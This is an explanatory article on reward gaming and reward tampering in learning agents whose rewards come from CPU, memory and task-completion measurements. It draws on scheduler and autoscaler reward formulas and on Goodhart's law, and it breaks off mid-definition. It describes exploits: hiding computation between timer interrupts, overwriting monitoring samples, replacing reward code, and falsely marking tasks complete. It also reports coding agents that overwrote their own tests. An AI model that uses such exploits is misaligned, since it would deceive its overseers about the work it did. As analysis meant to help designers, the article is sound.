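# How Learning Agents Game and Tamper with Rewards Built from Their Own CPU, Memory and Task Measurements

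## Resource measurements as a source of reward: the basic concepts

Computers keep resource measurements, which are figures on their own work, such as how long their processors have been busy, how much memory a program holds, how long a job took, and how many jobs have finished. Administrators use these measurements to find faults. Engineers also use them to train or select programs that improve with experience, such as a scheduler that spreads jobs over servers or a language model that rewrites code to run faster. Because the machine already produces the measurements, using them as a score takes little extra work.

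A learning program can increase a reward based on its own resource and task measurements by doing its work better, by behaving in ways that the measurements wrongly record as better work, or by altering the measurements. Researchers have run few direct experiments on rewards based on CPU and memory readings, and the most complete evidence comes from systems rewarded for fast code. The same concepts apply in both settings, and most come from reinforcement learning.

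### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, divide time into steps. At each step the program that learns, the agent, takes an action and receives an observation, and a reward function supplies a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses: given the history of actions and observations so far, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which adds up rewards over time, often with a discount:

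G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

For the scheduler, the observation might be the length of the queue and the load on each server, the action might be the choice of a server for the next job, and the reward might be one point per finished job minus a small penalty for each second of processor time. The agent learns its policy by trying assignments, and training makes the ones that led to high reward more likely.

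The reward may not match what the designer wants. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the intended task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Similar terms are the true objective, which is what the designer wants whether or not anything measures it, and the proxy reward, which is the computed number that stands in for it. The scheduler's designer presumably wants customers to get correct results promptly, but no term in the reward above covers correctness. Goodhart's law describes the usual result, which is that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure.

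Evolutionary search also works from a score, but it improves a population of programs and needs no trained policy. A language model proposes a changed version of a program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the search keeps the better versions as parents for the next round. In *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026), which applies the method to calculations in particle physics, the language model's weights stay fixed throughout a run and only the population changes. A program that scores well through an exploit can still come to dominate the population, because its descendants inherit the exploit. In the worst run of a transaction-scheduling task in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at that level.

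The two methods can also run together. In *From Search to Signal* (2026), the language model that proposes programs is trained during the search. Each program has a fitness, which measures its performance on the task, and the model's response has a separate reward, which is used to train the model.

A language model can pursue a higher score without training or a population, by revising its work after each round of feedback. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one model edited essays while a second model rated them. The ratings rose while the quality, as judged by humans, stayed the same or fell. *COBALT* (2026) describes a related effect in programming, where models given feedback from incorrect tests changed their code toward the wrong answers, although they could not alter the tests.

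These processes store exploits in different places. Training stores an exploit in the policy's parameters, and the policy may carry it to new tasks. Evolutionary search stores it in saved programs, so deleting those programs removes it. Revision leaves it in the text of one session, though the same model may well find it again in the next one.

### What each measurement records

CPU time is the time a process (a running program) has actively used a processor. GNU's *Time Basics*, part of the manual for a standard programming library, excludes time the process spends waiting for external events. Linux man-pages' *time(7)* divides CPU time into user time, when the program's own code runs, and system time, when the kernel (the core of the operating system) works on the program's behalf.

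Wall-clock time is the time from a program's start to its finish. A program that computes for one second and sleeps for ten uses one second of CPU time but takes eleven seconds of wall-clock time. One that keeps four processors busy for a second uses four seconds of CPU time and takes one second of wall-clock time. GNU recommends CPU time for judging a program's efficiency and dismisses wall-clock time as useless for this purpose, since the process may be waiting for a disk or for its turn on the processor. A user waiting for the program to finish would probably prefer wall-clock time as the measure.

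The total also depends on which processes it covers. The Linux function getrusage can report on a process's children, the programs it has started. According to the Linux man-pages' *getrusage(2)*, the total includes a child only after the child has ended and its parent has waited for it, meaning collected its exit status.

CPU utilisation is the share of available time that a processor is busy, but a busy processor may be doing little work. Gregg (2017), in *CPU Utilization is Wrong*, explains that the figure covers all time in which the processor was not running its idle task, including time stalled on slow memory. In one of Gregg's measurements, processors able to complete four instructions per clock cycle averaged 0.78, about a fifth of their top speed. Time spent in a spin lock, a loop that repeatedly checks whether a shared resource is free, also counts as busy, though the loop makes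 no progress. Averaging can also hide short peaks, so a figure of 80% over a minute may include bursts at 100%.

The percentage also does not show how much capacity remains. In *%CPU Utilization Is A Lie*, Long (2025) ran stress tests on a 24-core desktop machine and compared reported utilisation with a count of completed operations. At a reported 50%, the machine was doing 60 to 65% of its maximum work on a general mix of tests, and 80 to 100% on matrix arithmetic. This is mainly because pairs of the reported cores share physical hardware. Long tested only one processor and expects results on others to differ widely.

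Memory use is usually measured by resident set size, the number of pages (small fixed-size blocks) that a process has in physical memory. Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_stat(5)* defines this count to exclude pages swapped out to disk and pages not yet loaded. The quick reading is also inaccurate because of a kernel optimisation, and Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_statm(5)* gives a much slower alternative for when accuracy is needed. Jann Horn, who proposed documenting the problem, showed a test program whose quick reading stayed at 68 kB while the accurate one rose from 616 to 776 kB. For child processes, getrusage reports only the peak of the largest single child, so three children that each hold 400 MB at once are reported as 400 MB, although together they occupy up to 1,200 MB.

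A task count records how often an event that the designer defined as completion has occurred. It doesn't measure the task's size or difficulty or, without a further check, whether anyone did it properly. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models a set of tasks in separate files, one of which was empty. The models knew that the evaluation code would check only that every task had an answer in the right basic format. In one run, a model made up a summary of a nonexistent article, and the task counted as complete under that check.

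### One reading, from event to reward

Suppose an engineer wants a background service to use little processor time. The service runs on a machine with one processor, and the agent that controls it earns a reward of 1 − u, where u is the busy share of the last five seconds. The reading reaches the agent through a measurement chain:

1. Event: the service runs on the processor.
2. Counter: a timer interrupts the processor at fixed intervals, by default 250 times a second on Linux. At each interrupt the kernel adds one to a counter for whatever kind of task is running at that moment.
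3. Sampling: a monitoring program reads the counters at the start and end of the five seconds.
4. Aggregation: the monitoring program takes the differences and divides the busy counts by all counts. If the processor was busy at 250 of the 1,250 interrupts, u is 0.2.
5. Reward function: the agent receives 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.

The second step is the weak one, because the counter reflects only what is running when the interrupt arrives. Linux kernel documentation's *CPU load* describes a task that starts just after one interrupt and sleeps just before the next. The true load is close to 99%, but the reading is 0%, so the reward above would give that task a perfect 1. The page includes a short program that deliberately avoids being counted this way. It measures how many rounds of a loop fit between two timer signals, then runs two thirds of that number and sleeps until the next signal. Case collections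 record a cruder method, in which programs slept to avoid a CPU limit.

An agent can act on the work, the reading or the reward code. When acting on the work, it might provide the same service with less computation, as the engineer hopes, or it might fit the same computation into the gaps between interrupts. It might change the reading by overwriting the file where the monitoring program stores its samples, or change the reward code by replacing 1 − u with the constant 1.

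### Gaming and tampering

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It helps to reserve the term for cases where the agent leaves the measurement intact, such as the computation hidden between interrupts. A designer cannot tell from the score alone whether an agent is gaming the objective or has found a clever solution that the designer had not thought of. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on a spectrum and know of no objective way to tell them apart.

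Reward tampering means changing the process that computes the reward. Leike and colleagues list the parts an agent might interfere with: the human feedback that trains a learned reward function, the observation the function takes as input, the function's code, and the machine register that holds the result. Everitt and colleagues analyse the problem with causal diagrams and divide it into tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs.

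*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) gives an example of gaming from Cloudcast, a task in which a program must broadcast data across a cloud network at low cost. A language model was supposed to improve only the function that finds routes, but it could rewrite the whole file. It produced a program that left out part of the data and cut the measured cost by 90%. The cost calculation was working as designed, since sending less data does cost less. As examples of tampering, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites coding agents that overwrote the tests for their programs or replaced the scoring function while it was in use.

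Another case from the same Cloudcast task is hard to classify as gaming or tampering. The simulator in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* priced each plan using link data from the program's own submission, when it should have used the network provided. Some plans passed the check that the transferred data reached every destination, but were priced at a fraction of their true cost. Running them again gave the same false price, and only comparing the submitted network with the one provided exposed the error. The fact that no program broke into anything suggests gaming, but the submission also supplied a false input to the cost calculation, which suggests tampering. Everitt and colleagues would ask whether the agent had changed the relation between the world and the reward function's input beyond its "intended range of variation". By that test this looks like tampering,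 because the designers presumably meant routes to vary and link prices to stay fixed. But the test depends on what the designers intended, and Everitt and colleagues themselves regard input tampering as one variety of gaming.

The distinction is still useful in practice. Leike and colleagues observe that gaming calls for a more accurate reward function, while tampering calls for stronger protection of the software and hardware that compute it. If the agent can edit the file that stores the reward function, even a perfect function won't prevent tampering.

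Papers use different names for gaming and tampering. Leike and colleagues call both "reward hacking", as many papers do. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as one part of the specification-gaming problem, and *COBALT* applies "specification gaming" to models that modify test cases, which is tampering as defined above. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some authors keep "reward hacking" for exploits that arise during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts its cases by whether the agent games a training signal or breaks the intended constraints of its environment, and describes these categories as somewhat overlapping.

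### Seeing a reading, earning reward on it, changing it

An agent may observe a resource reading, earn a reward computed from it, or be able to change it. Each of these can be true without the others, and descriptions of a system as "aware of its CPU use" or "optimising memory" often leave unclear which of them apply.

A scheduler that earns reward only for correctly finished jobs may use the load on each server only as an observation. It has no incentive to falsify the load readings, because false readings would make its choices worse. A backup script with write access to the monitoring logs could alter the readings, but it doesn't use them or gain from them, so it has only control.

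An agent can be trained on a reward that depends on measurements it never observes. In *From Search to Signal*, for example, the reward calculation can use records of the search that are not in the language model's prompt. Training still works because it reinforces whatever behaviour came before a high reward, whether or not the model sees that reward. An agent can therefore learn to exploit a CPU counter it has never read.

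Many program-search systems aim to let an agent observe its measurements and be rewarded for them without being able to control them. The agent in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) receives the evaluator's metrics after every submission, and the evaluator scores a single program file. The agent runs its own experiments in a fresh temporary directory, and its instructions forbid touching files outside it. An instruction is weaker than a barrier, so whether the agent lacks control depends on what its code can access when it runs. *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* describes a stricter arrangement, in which candidate programs cannot write to the part of the system that contains the evaluator.

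The combinations also affect what an agent can gain from tampering. Everitt and colleagues point out that when the agent and the reward function share one observation, corrupting it deprives the agent of information it may need to act well. If the reward function has a separate feed, the agent can corrupt that feed without affecting its own observations. A monitoring program that reports CPU use only to the reward function is one such feed.

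## How reward functions are built from CPU, memory and task statistics

An agent can maximise the reward 1 − u from the background-service example by switching the service off, so designers combine resource measurements with some measure of the work done. Most published formulas come from schedulers, which choose the jobs that run next, and autoscalers, which adjust how many copies of a service run or how much processor time and memory each copy gets. The exploits described below come from analysing the formulas, except where a named paper reports observing them.

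### A server that gains by refusing work

Consider an invented server to which users offer 100 tasks. The agent decides which tasks to accept, and its reward is

R = (1 − C) + (1 − M) + w × (completed tasks / accepted tasks)

Here C is the share of processor capacity in use, M is the share of memory in use, and w is a weight set to 1. An honest policy accepts every task and completes 95 of them. A selective policy accepts five tasks and completes all five. An empty policy accepts every task, does almost no work, and marks every task complete.

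| Policy | C | M | Accepted | Counted as completed | Score | Score if divided by offered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.60 | 100 | 95 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Selective | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 2.85 | 1.90 |
| Empty | 0.05 | 0.10 | 100 | 100 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

The selective policy scores higher than the honest one on all three terms. Its task term, the completion ratio, is higher because refused tasks are left out of the denominator, so raising w doesn't help.

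Dividing by offered tasks lowers the selective policy's score to 1.90 at w = 1, which is still higher than the honest policy's. But a large enough weight now reverses the order. The honest policy scores 0.70 + 0.95w and the selective policy 1.85 + 0.05w, so the honest policy scores higher once w exceeds 1.15/0.90, or about 1.28. This threshold would be lower for tasks that needed less processor time and memory.

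The empty policy still scores well with any weight and either denominator, because the count of completed tasks is wrong. That count would include the invented summary of a nonexistent article described earlier.

### Penalties for waiting jobs

DeepRM, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2016, learns to schedule jobs on a cluster (a group of linked computers) according to their processor and memory needs. Cunha and Chaimowicz (2021), in *On the impact of MDP design for Reinforcement Learning agents*, restate its reward at each time step as

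r = −Σ 1/Tⱼ, summed over every job j in the system

Tⱼ is the time job j takes to run once it starts. A job that spends Cⱼ steps in the system, waiting and running, adds a total penalty of Cⱼ/Tⱼ, called its slowdown. Without discounting, the return is therefore minus the sum of all slowdowns, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Resource Multi-Machine Job Scheduling* (2017) notes for a similar reward.

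The formula favours short jobs. Cunha and Chaimowicz describe two processors and three single-processor jobs that take two, three and four steps. If the four-step job waits for the two-step job to finish, the average slowdown is 7/6. If the two-step job waits for the three-step job instead, the average is 3/2. According to *A View on Deep Reinforcement Learning in System Optimization* (2019), DeepRM learned to hold back large jobs to leave room for small ones. This follows from the stated objective, but the owner of a large job might not want it. The same paper describes an alternative reward, minus the number of unfinished jobs, which minimises average completion time and penalises each step of waiting equally for every job.

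Both rewards penalise a job only while it is in the system. If the scheduler rejects a job, or the job crashes and nobody resubmits it, the penalty stops exactly as if the job had finished. To guard against one form of this when re-testing DeepRM, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, checked that no jobs silently disappeared at admission. The penalty also stops when a training episode ends. In a 100-step simulation, a 48-step job that never starts adds a penalty of only 1/48 per step, and nothing after step 100.

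Cunha and Chaimowicz also tried a narrower sum. Their agent can choose only among the jobs at the front of the queue, ten in their experiments, and the revised reward counts only those:

r = −Σ 1/Tⱼ over the waiting jobs the agent can choose, or 0 if it has just scheduled a job

They reasoned that penalties for jobs outside the agent's direct influence only add noise to the signal. But with this change, jobs further back in the queue add no penalty. Suppose processors are scarce and ten 48-step jobs fill the front of the queue. Together they add a penalty of 10/48, or about 0.21, per step, however many one-step jobs are waiting behind them. If the agent starts one of the long jobs, a one-step job moves forward and adds a full point of penalty for every step it then waits. The agent may score better by leaving the long jobs where they are.

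The published results show no sign of this. Cunha and Chaimowicz judged the trained agents by average slowdown, not by the narrowed reward. In the ten scenarios they compared in detail, the revised design was significantly better than the original in five and significantly worse in one. The revised design also changed how the agent observed the cluster and when it had to act, so the results don't isolate the effect of the reward.

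Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *RLScheduler*, point out that slowdown overemphasises very short jobs. A one-second job that waits 99 seconds has a slowdown of 100. Their bounded version treats any job shorter than ten seconds as if it took ten, which reduces the figure to 10. They also withhold the reward until the agent has scheduled every job in the sequence, so it can't avoid a penalty by leaving a job unscheduled. Their scheduler can instead be trained on utilisation, the share of the cluster's machines allocated to jobs. A machine allocated to a stalled job counts as much as one allocated to a productive job.

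### Saving cores and memory within a limit

Reclaimer assigns processor cores to microservices, the small programs that together make up an online service. Each second, in the formula of Fettes, Karanth and colleagues (2023), in *Reclaimer*, the agent receives

r = −1 if L > Q

r = α(1 − g) if L ≤ Q

L is the 99th-percentile latency, the response time that 99% of requests stay within. Q is the limit on L, which is 200 milliseconds for a hotel-booking benchmark and 500 for a social-media one. g is the share of the maximum core allocation that the agent granted one second earlier, and α is a positive weight. The agent earns more reward by granting fewer cores, as long as the service meets its latency limit.

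The weight α sets how many missed limits a given saving is worth. Fettes and colleagues observe that a larger α makes the agent more tolerant of occasional misses. Under the formula, a cautious policy that grants 60% of the cores and never misses averages a reward of 0.4α per second. A lean policy that grants 30% and misses in a fraction p of seconds averages 0.7α(1 − p) − p. The lean policy earns more when p is below 2.8% for α = 0.1, 17.6% for α = 1, and 37.5% for α = 10.

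Fettes and colleagues tried those three values and chose 1. In their tests, Reclaimer never missed the limit, and it used 38% to 74% fewer cores on average than a standard rule-based method. It therefore did not make the trade that the formula allows. One likely reason is that shortages have lasting effects. In a demonstration, 10 seconds with too few cores filled the queues, which then took 15 seconds to empty at full allocation.

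The formula has other gaps. The penalty is the same at 201 milliseconds as at 20 seconds, so once a miss is certain, limiting the delay doesn't improve that second's reward. The slowest 1% of requests can take any length of time without lowering the reward. The formula also has no term for failed requests, although the agent observes how many there are. If an overloaded microservice returned errors quickly, and the latency figure included them, the reward could rise while users' requests failed.

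Pramono, Ren and Peng (2026), in *VERA*, apply a similar idea to memory. Their agent adjusts a program's memory limit every two seconds in training, and the operating system kills a program that exceeds its limit. The main term depends on ρ, the memory in use divided by the limit, with a target ρ* of about 0.87:

r = ρ/ρ* if ρ ≤ ρ*

r = max(0, 1 − 10(ρ − ρ*)) if ρ > ρ*

If memory use exceeds the limit, a penalty between −2 and −4 replaces every other reward term, so savings in the same step cannot offset a crash.

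Rewards from later steps could still outweigh the crash penalty. Pramono and colleagues describe how an agent could come out ahead by cutting memory aggressively, crashing the program, recovering slowly, and then collecting the efficiency reward for a long time. At the maximum of 1 point per step, four steps would offset the worst crash penalty. They present this as a property of the reward rather than observed behavior, and they prevent it by ending the episode at the crash. This works only because the future rewards the agent loses would mostly have been positive. Under DeepRM's reward, which is never positive, ending the episode early would let the agent escape further penalties.

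They also had to account for programs that have not yet started their main computation. Such a program uses almost no memory, so its limit looks far too high. The efficiency term would then reward the agent for cutting memory just before the program needs it. To prevent this, they made the reward neutral while the program is idle and its processor use is low. The crash penalty alone did not always stop the agent from cutting memory when a program was already short of it, so they added a further penalty for doing that. The best version would have reclaimed 31.6% of the spare memory over 100 runs and set the limit too low in one of them. Its recommendations were only logged, and the runs kept their original limits.

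A policy that saves resources and ruins the service isn't necessarily gaming its reward. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, used

r = −(0.01n + λv)

where n is the number of running copies of a service, between 1 and 10, and λ is 1. The value of v is 1 if the service breaks its service-level objective, a promised level of service such as a maximum response time, and 0 otherwise. Going from ten copies to one saves 0.09 per step, far less than the cost of one violation. Yet one learning algorithm settled on a single copy in every training run. It had the lowest running cost and the worst combined score on all five changing workloads. Because the reward rated this policy badly, the failure was in the training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues attribute it to an algorithm that produces continuous values for a decision about whole copies.

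### Multiplying CPU waste, delay and memory waste

Bader, Zunker and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Reinforcement Learning for Task Resource Allocation in Scientific Workflows*, train agents to choose the cores and memory for each task in a long scientific computation. One of their rewards is a product:

R = −U × (t / t̄) × V

U is the number of unused cores, with a minimum of 0.1. The slowdown factor t/t̄ is the task's running time divided by its historical average. V is the assigned memory multiplied by the share of it that goes unused, which is counted as at least 25%. Bader and colleagues set this 25% minimum to discourage the agent from assigning so little memory that the task fails. The minimum reduces the gain from assigning less memory but doesn't remove it, because V still shrinks with the amount assigned.

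When a reward is a product, one very small factor can outweigh a large one. For example, a task that needs 32 core-minutes of computation might normally run for ten minutes on four cores, keeping 3.2 of them busy, and would take 32 minutes on one core. Without the memory factor, which is the same in both cases, the reward is −0.8 × 1 = −0.8 for four cores and −0.1 × 3.2 = −0.32 for one core. The one-core allocation gets the higher reward even though the user waits more than three times as long.

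Bader and colleagues built a second type of agent that chooses only the cores, with the reward

R = −t × (1 + unused cores)

On the same task, four cores score −10 × 1.8 = −18 and one core scores −32, so this formula favours the faster allocation. They included running time because otherwise, they warned, the agent would always allocate as little as possible. The product also includes running time, but in this example the drop in U outweighs it.

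Slow runs also raise later scores, because they increase the historical average t̄. As they accumulate, t̄ rises towards 32 minutes and the score of the one-core allocation climbs from −0.32 to −0.1, although the task is no faster. A fixed reference time would prevent this.

In the tests, the default settings wasted about 61 core-hours, while the agent with the product reward wasted 34 and the agents with separate rewards for cores and memory wasted 10. The agents also used different learning methods, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward formulas alone. A non-learning method that often assigned many cores used 102 core-hours on workflows for which the other methods used about 80. Any reward that penalises only unused cores would count the extra 22 or so core-hours as productive.

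### Keeping a reading near a set point

Homeostatic rewards take their name from the way animals hold their temperature or blood sugar within a safe range. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, gives a general form for artificial agents:

r = r_task − λ Σ ρᵢ Φ(vᵢ)

Each vᵢ is an internal variable, such as available energy or temperature. Φ is a penalty that grows as the variable leaves its preferred range, ρᵢ is the variable's importance, and λ weights the sum of the penalties against the task reward r_task. Candia-Rivera suggests that such a reward may keep task success from compensating for internal instability. Subtracting the penalties doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough task reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

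Unlike a reward for low use, a reward for staying within a preferred range does not automatically give an idle machine the best score. But an agent can reach the range without doing anything useful. If the preferred CPU range is 40 to 70% and the real work needs only 10%, the agent can run an empty loop to add the other 30 percentage points. If the real work needs 90%, it can drop requests to bring usage down.

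An autoscaler described by Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, lets the agent choose the set point. The agent controls a service on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running many copies of a program. Every minute it selects a CPU target T of 30, 50, 70 or 90%, and Kubernetes adds or removes copies to approach that target. The reward is

R = 0.55 R_latency + 0.25 R_CPU + 0.12 R_success + 0.08 R_stability

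- R_latency is 1 when average latency is at most 20 milliseconds, falls to 0.5 at 50 milliseconds, and is negative beyond that, down to −1.
- R_CPU is 1 when CPU use u is within 10 percentage points of T, and exp(−((u − T)/50)²) otherwise.
- R_success is 1 when at least 99% of requests succeed, and the logarithm of the success ratio otherwise.
- R_stability is −0.1 for each copy added or removed in a change of up to two copies, and −0.5 per copy in a larger change.

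R_CPU is the same whether the service runs at 30% CPU with a 30% target or at 90% with a 90% target, although the lower target needs about three times as many copies for the same load. It therefore measures how closely CPU use matches the target the agent chose, not efficiency. Shaikh and colleagues chose this design deliberately, arguing that aiming for one fixed CPU level often makes the agent and Kubernetes work against each other, whereas R_CPU encourages the agent to provide the capacity its declared target requires.

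The agent could raise this term by choosing a target close to its existing CPU use. At the trained agent's average use of 15.8%, R_CPU would be about 0.31 with a target of 70% and 0.92 with a target of 30%. The agent did choose 30% most of the time, in every training run on both test clusters. That isn't enough to conclude it was gaming the term, because a low target also makes Kubernetes add copies sooner, which reduces latency, and latency has the largest weight. Average latency was in fact within 50 milliseconds 98.8% of the time. Training another agent with a fixed set point in R_CPU would help distinguish the two explanations.

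The agent has a second control, which multiplies the incoming test load by one, two or three. No term rewards serving more requests, but extra load raises CPU use. With use at 15% and a target of 30%, doubling the load would raise R_CPU from 0.91 to 1 if the number of copies stayed the same. The mean reward was 0.637 in a single run with the multiplier fixed at one, and averaged 0.714 over five runs on the same cluster in which the agent could change it. Because load differed between runs, this comparison can't show why the reward was lower with the multiplier fixed.

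Shaikh and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the weights. They raised and lowered each weight by 50% and recalculated the rewards for recorded runs. The ranking of the controllers stayed the same in all 12 variants and in 81 combinations that varied the weights together, where the smallest lead was 0.067. Over the tested range, the latency weight changed the agent's mean reward by 0.449, the CPU weight by 0.230, the success weight by 0.120 and the stability weight by 0.055. The test only rescored policies that were already trained, so an agent trained from the start with other weights might have learned different behaviour.

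The choice of statistic also affects what the reward penalises. In the same tests, a rule-based autoscaler's average latency never exceeded 50 milliseconds, but its 90th-percentile latency did in about 5% of the one-minute intervals, in bursts of up to 24 intervals in a row. R_latency uses the average, so it would not have penalised these bursts.

### A re-evaluation of three learned controllers

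Papers on these systems usually support their reward designs by showing that the trained agent outperforms a rule-based controller. In June 2026, Khilji and colleagues re-tested three influential examples: DeepRM, Decima (a scheduler for jobs made of dependent stages), and an autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues. They preregistered nine predictions, one for each system under each of three disturbances: delayed readings, a workload with more extreme values, and deliberately misleading observations. In each case, they predicted that the learned controller's performance would degrade more than the rule-based controller's.

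Seven of the nine predictions failed. The other two concerned the Rossi autoscaler, where the rule already had a lower cost before any disturbance. Khilji and colleagues do not conclude that learned controllers are robust, because several of the rules performed unrealistically badly. When readings were ten seconds late, the Rossi autoscaler beat the rule supplied with its simulator by 965 cost units, mainly because that rule kept switching between the minimum and maximum number of copies. It beat a realistic version of the standard Kubernetes controller, which damps such swings, by only 23 units. The Kubernetes controller had a lower cost in the other three conditions.

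DeepRM's rule-based baseline did nothing in 68.6% of the delayed steps because of how the test handled outdated decisions. Handling them differently reduced DeepRM's lead by 63%. Decima's published 21% improvement came from a live cluster and can't be reproduced with the released code. In that code, its lead over the strongest supplied rule was 3.0%.

Khilji and colleagues list the use of service-level objectives as proxy rewards among the hazards of this field, but they did not test it, so their study does not estimate how often agents exploit resource-based rewards. It does show that delayed readings can distort a comparison. *Challenges in Designing Robust RL-Based Autoscalers* (Asadi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) also lists unreliable and delayed measurements as one of three reasons few operators use learned autoscalers.

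The Rossi autoscaler's cost formula is the closest the re-evaluation comes to a reward problem. It weights meeting the service agreement at 0.90, resources at 0.09 and configuration changes at 0.01. The learned controller made about 1,500 configuration changes per test window, compared with 56 for the simple rule, but at a weight of 0.01 those changes barely affect the score. When Khilji and colleagues raised that weight to 0.30, the simple rule's lead under normal conditions grew from 99 to 487 cost units. The winner stayed the same in every comparison, but the combined cost alone would not have shown how many more changes the learned controller made.

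### Constraints and weighted sums

Khilji and colleagues object to using weighted sums as rewards. They argue that a service-level objective is a condition the system must meet, and that making it one term in a sum lets an agent accept violations in exchange for savings elsewhere. They call this a "category error", which even perfect measurements would not fix. They recommend treating such objectives as constraints or as preferred distributions of outcomes, and reporting violations, configuration changes and latency separately.

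In a constrained problem, the agent maximises one quantity while keeping another within a limit:

maximise the expected total of r, subject to the expected total of c being at most d

For example, c might be 1 whenever the service misses its objective, and d might be the number of misses allowed. For the invented task server, the designer could require the agent to complete at least 95% of offered tasks while using as little processor time and memory as possible. This requirement would rule out the selective policy regardless of how much it saved, and the designer wouldn't need to know that the critical weight is 1.28.

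One practical reason to keep a sum is that standard reinforcement learning algorithms take a single number as the reward. A sum can also work when the goal is a constraint. Fettes and colleagues want Reclaimer to use the fewest cores while latency always stays below the limit. They train it on a reward with a penalty, and Reclaimer met the limit throughout their tests.

A strict constraint also cannot rank options that all violate it. In the benchmark by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, the best-known algorithm had 54% fewer violations than the rule-based controller on bursty traffic, at 24% higher cost. A limit of zero violations would reject both, while a weighted sum can choose between them. Similarly, a penalty that grows with latency gives the agent a reason to keep delays short during an overload, even after it has missed the target.

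The two approaches also overlap, because a common way to solve a constrained problem is to train on a weighted sum and adjust the weight during training, raising it while the agent violates the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. The required level of service then determines the weight, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. But the designer still has to define the limit carefully. If it applies only to the monthly average, an agent could meet it while concentrating all the failures in one day or on one group of customers.

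Neither approach corrects a false measurement. The empty policy, which marks all 100 tasks complete without doing them, satisfies the 95% constraint and uses almost no resources.

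## Why a good proxy fails under optimisation

A proxy reward usually starts out as a fair guide. Among the programs and policies an engineer has already seen, less processor time or more finished tasks may well go with better service. This relationship often weakens once a learner or a search uses the proxy to choose new behaviour. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens, building on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

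### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The regressional form comes from noise. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus a random error, so choosing the best measurement also means choosing a favourable error. Suppose an evaluator times 20 programs once each and keeps the fastest, although all 20 take 100 ms. The timing noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 ms. The lowest of 20 such readings is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the winner's reading will be about 90.7 ms. The apparent 9.3 ms improvement is entirely noise. With 1,000 equally fast programs, the expected error grows to about 16 ms.

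If the true times also vary, with the same standard deviation of 5 ms, the best of 20 readings is on average 13.2 ms below the mean, and half of that gap is a real difference in speed. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that when this is the only kind of error, the option with the best reading is still the best choice. Its reading is too low on average, however, so the evaluator should time the winner again. A second measurement with an independent error corrects this bias. Averaging 25 runs of each program would also reduce the expected error in the first example to 1.9 ms.

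How badly a proxy fails also depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A reward equal to the speed-up over a baseline could produce very large errors, because it divides by the measured time. If a program takes 100 ms, the same as its baseline, but is wrongly timed at 0.01 ms, its measured speed-up is 10,000 instead of 1, and it outscores programs that are actually faster.

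In the extremal form, optimisation moves the system outside the range in which the engineer observed the relationship. Sometimes the relationship fails there because the engineer's model was too simple. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals, the average response time is S/(1 − u), where S is the time one request takes to process and u is CPU utilisation. Between 10% and 50% utilisation, the response time rises from 1.1S to 2S, and a straight line fits it fairly well. At 95%, the same line predicts 3S, but the queueing model gives 20S. A controller that relied on the line would load its servers far too heavily.

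In other cases, optimisation changes the relationship between the measurement and the goal. A smaller resident set often means a leaner program. But if an agent pushes the resident set below what the program actively needs, the operating system starts moving pages to disk, and the resident set keeps shrinking while the program slows down.

The causal form occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. Busy servers tend to finish more tasks, because incoming requests increase both processor utilisation and the number of finished tasks. An administrator who therefore tried to raise utilisation could switch off half the cores of a server running at 40%. Utilisation would rise to about 80%, but the server would finish no more tasks than before. Selecting the busiest existing servers would not cause this problem.

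In the adversarial form, the agent's goals differ from those of the person who chose the measure. One version is the cobra effect, named after a supposed reward for dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The agent changes something that affects the measure but that the designer had treated as constant. The program described earlier, which computes only between timer interrupts, is an example because the designer had not expected timing to affect the CPU reading.

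Manheim and Garrabrant classify overwriting a measure as causal when the person in charge of the measure does it, and as adversarial when an agent with an incentive does it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserved the adversarial category for policies that actively manipulate the proxy. It described the models of the time as too weak to do this, but coding agents have since overwritten their own tests.

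### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy could make things worse at all, whatever the mechanism. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

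J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

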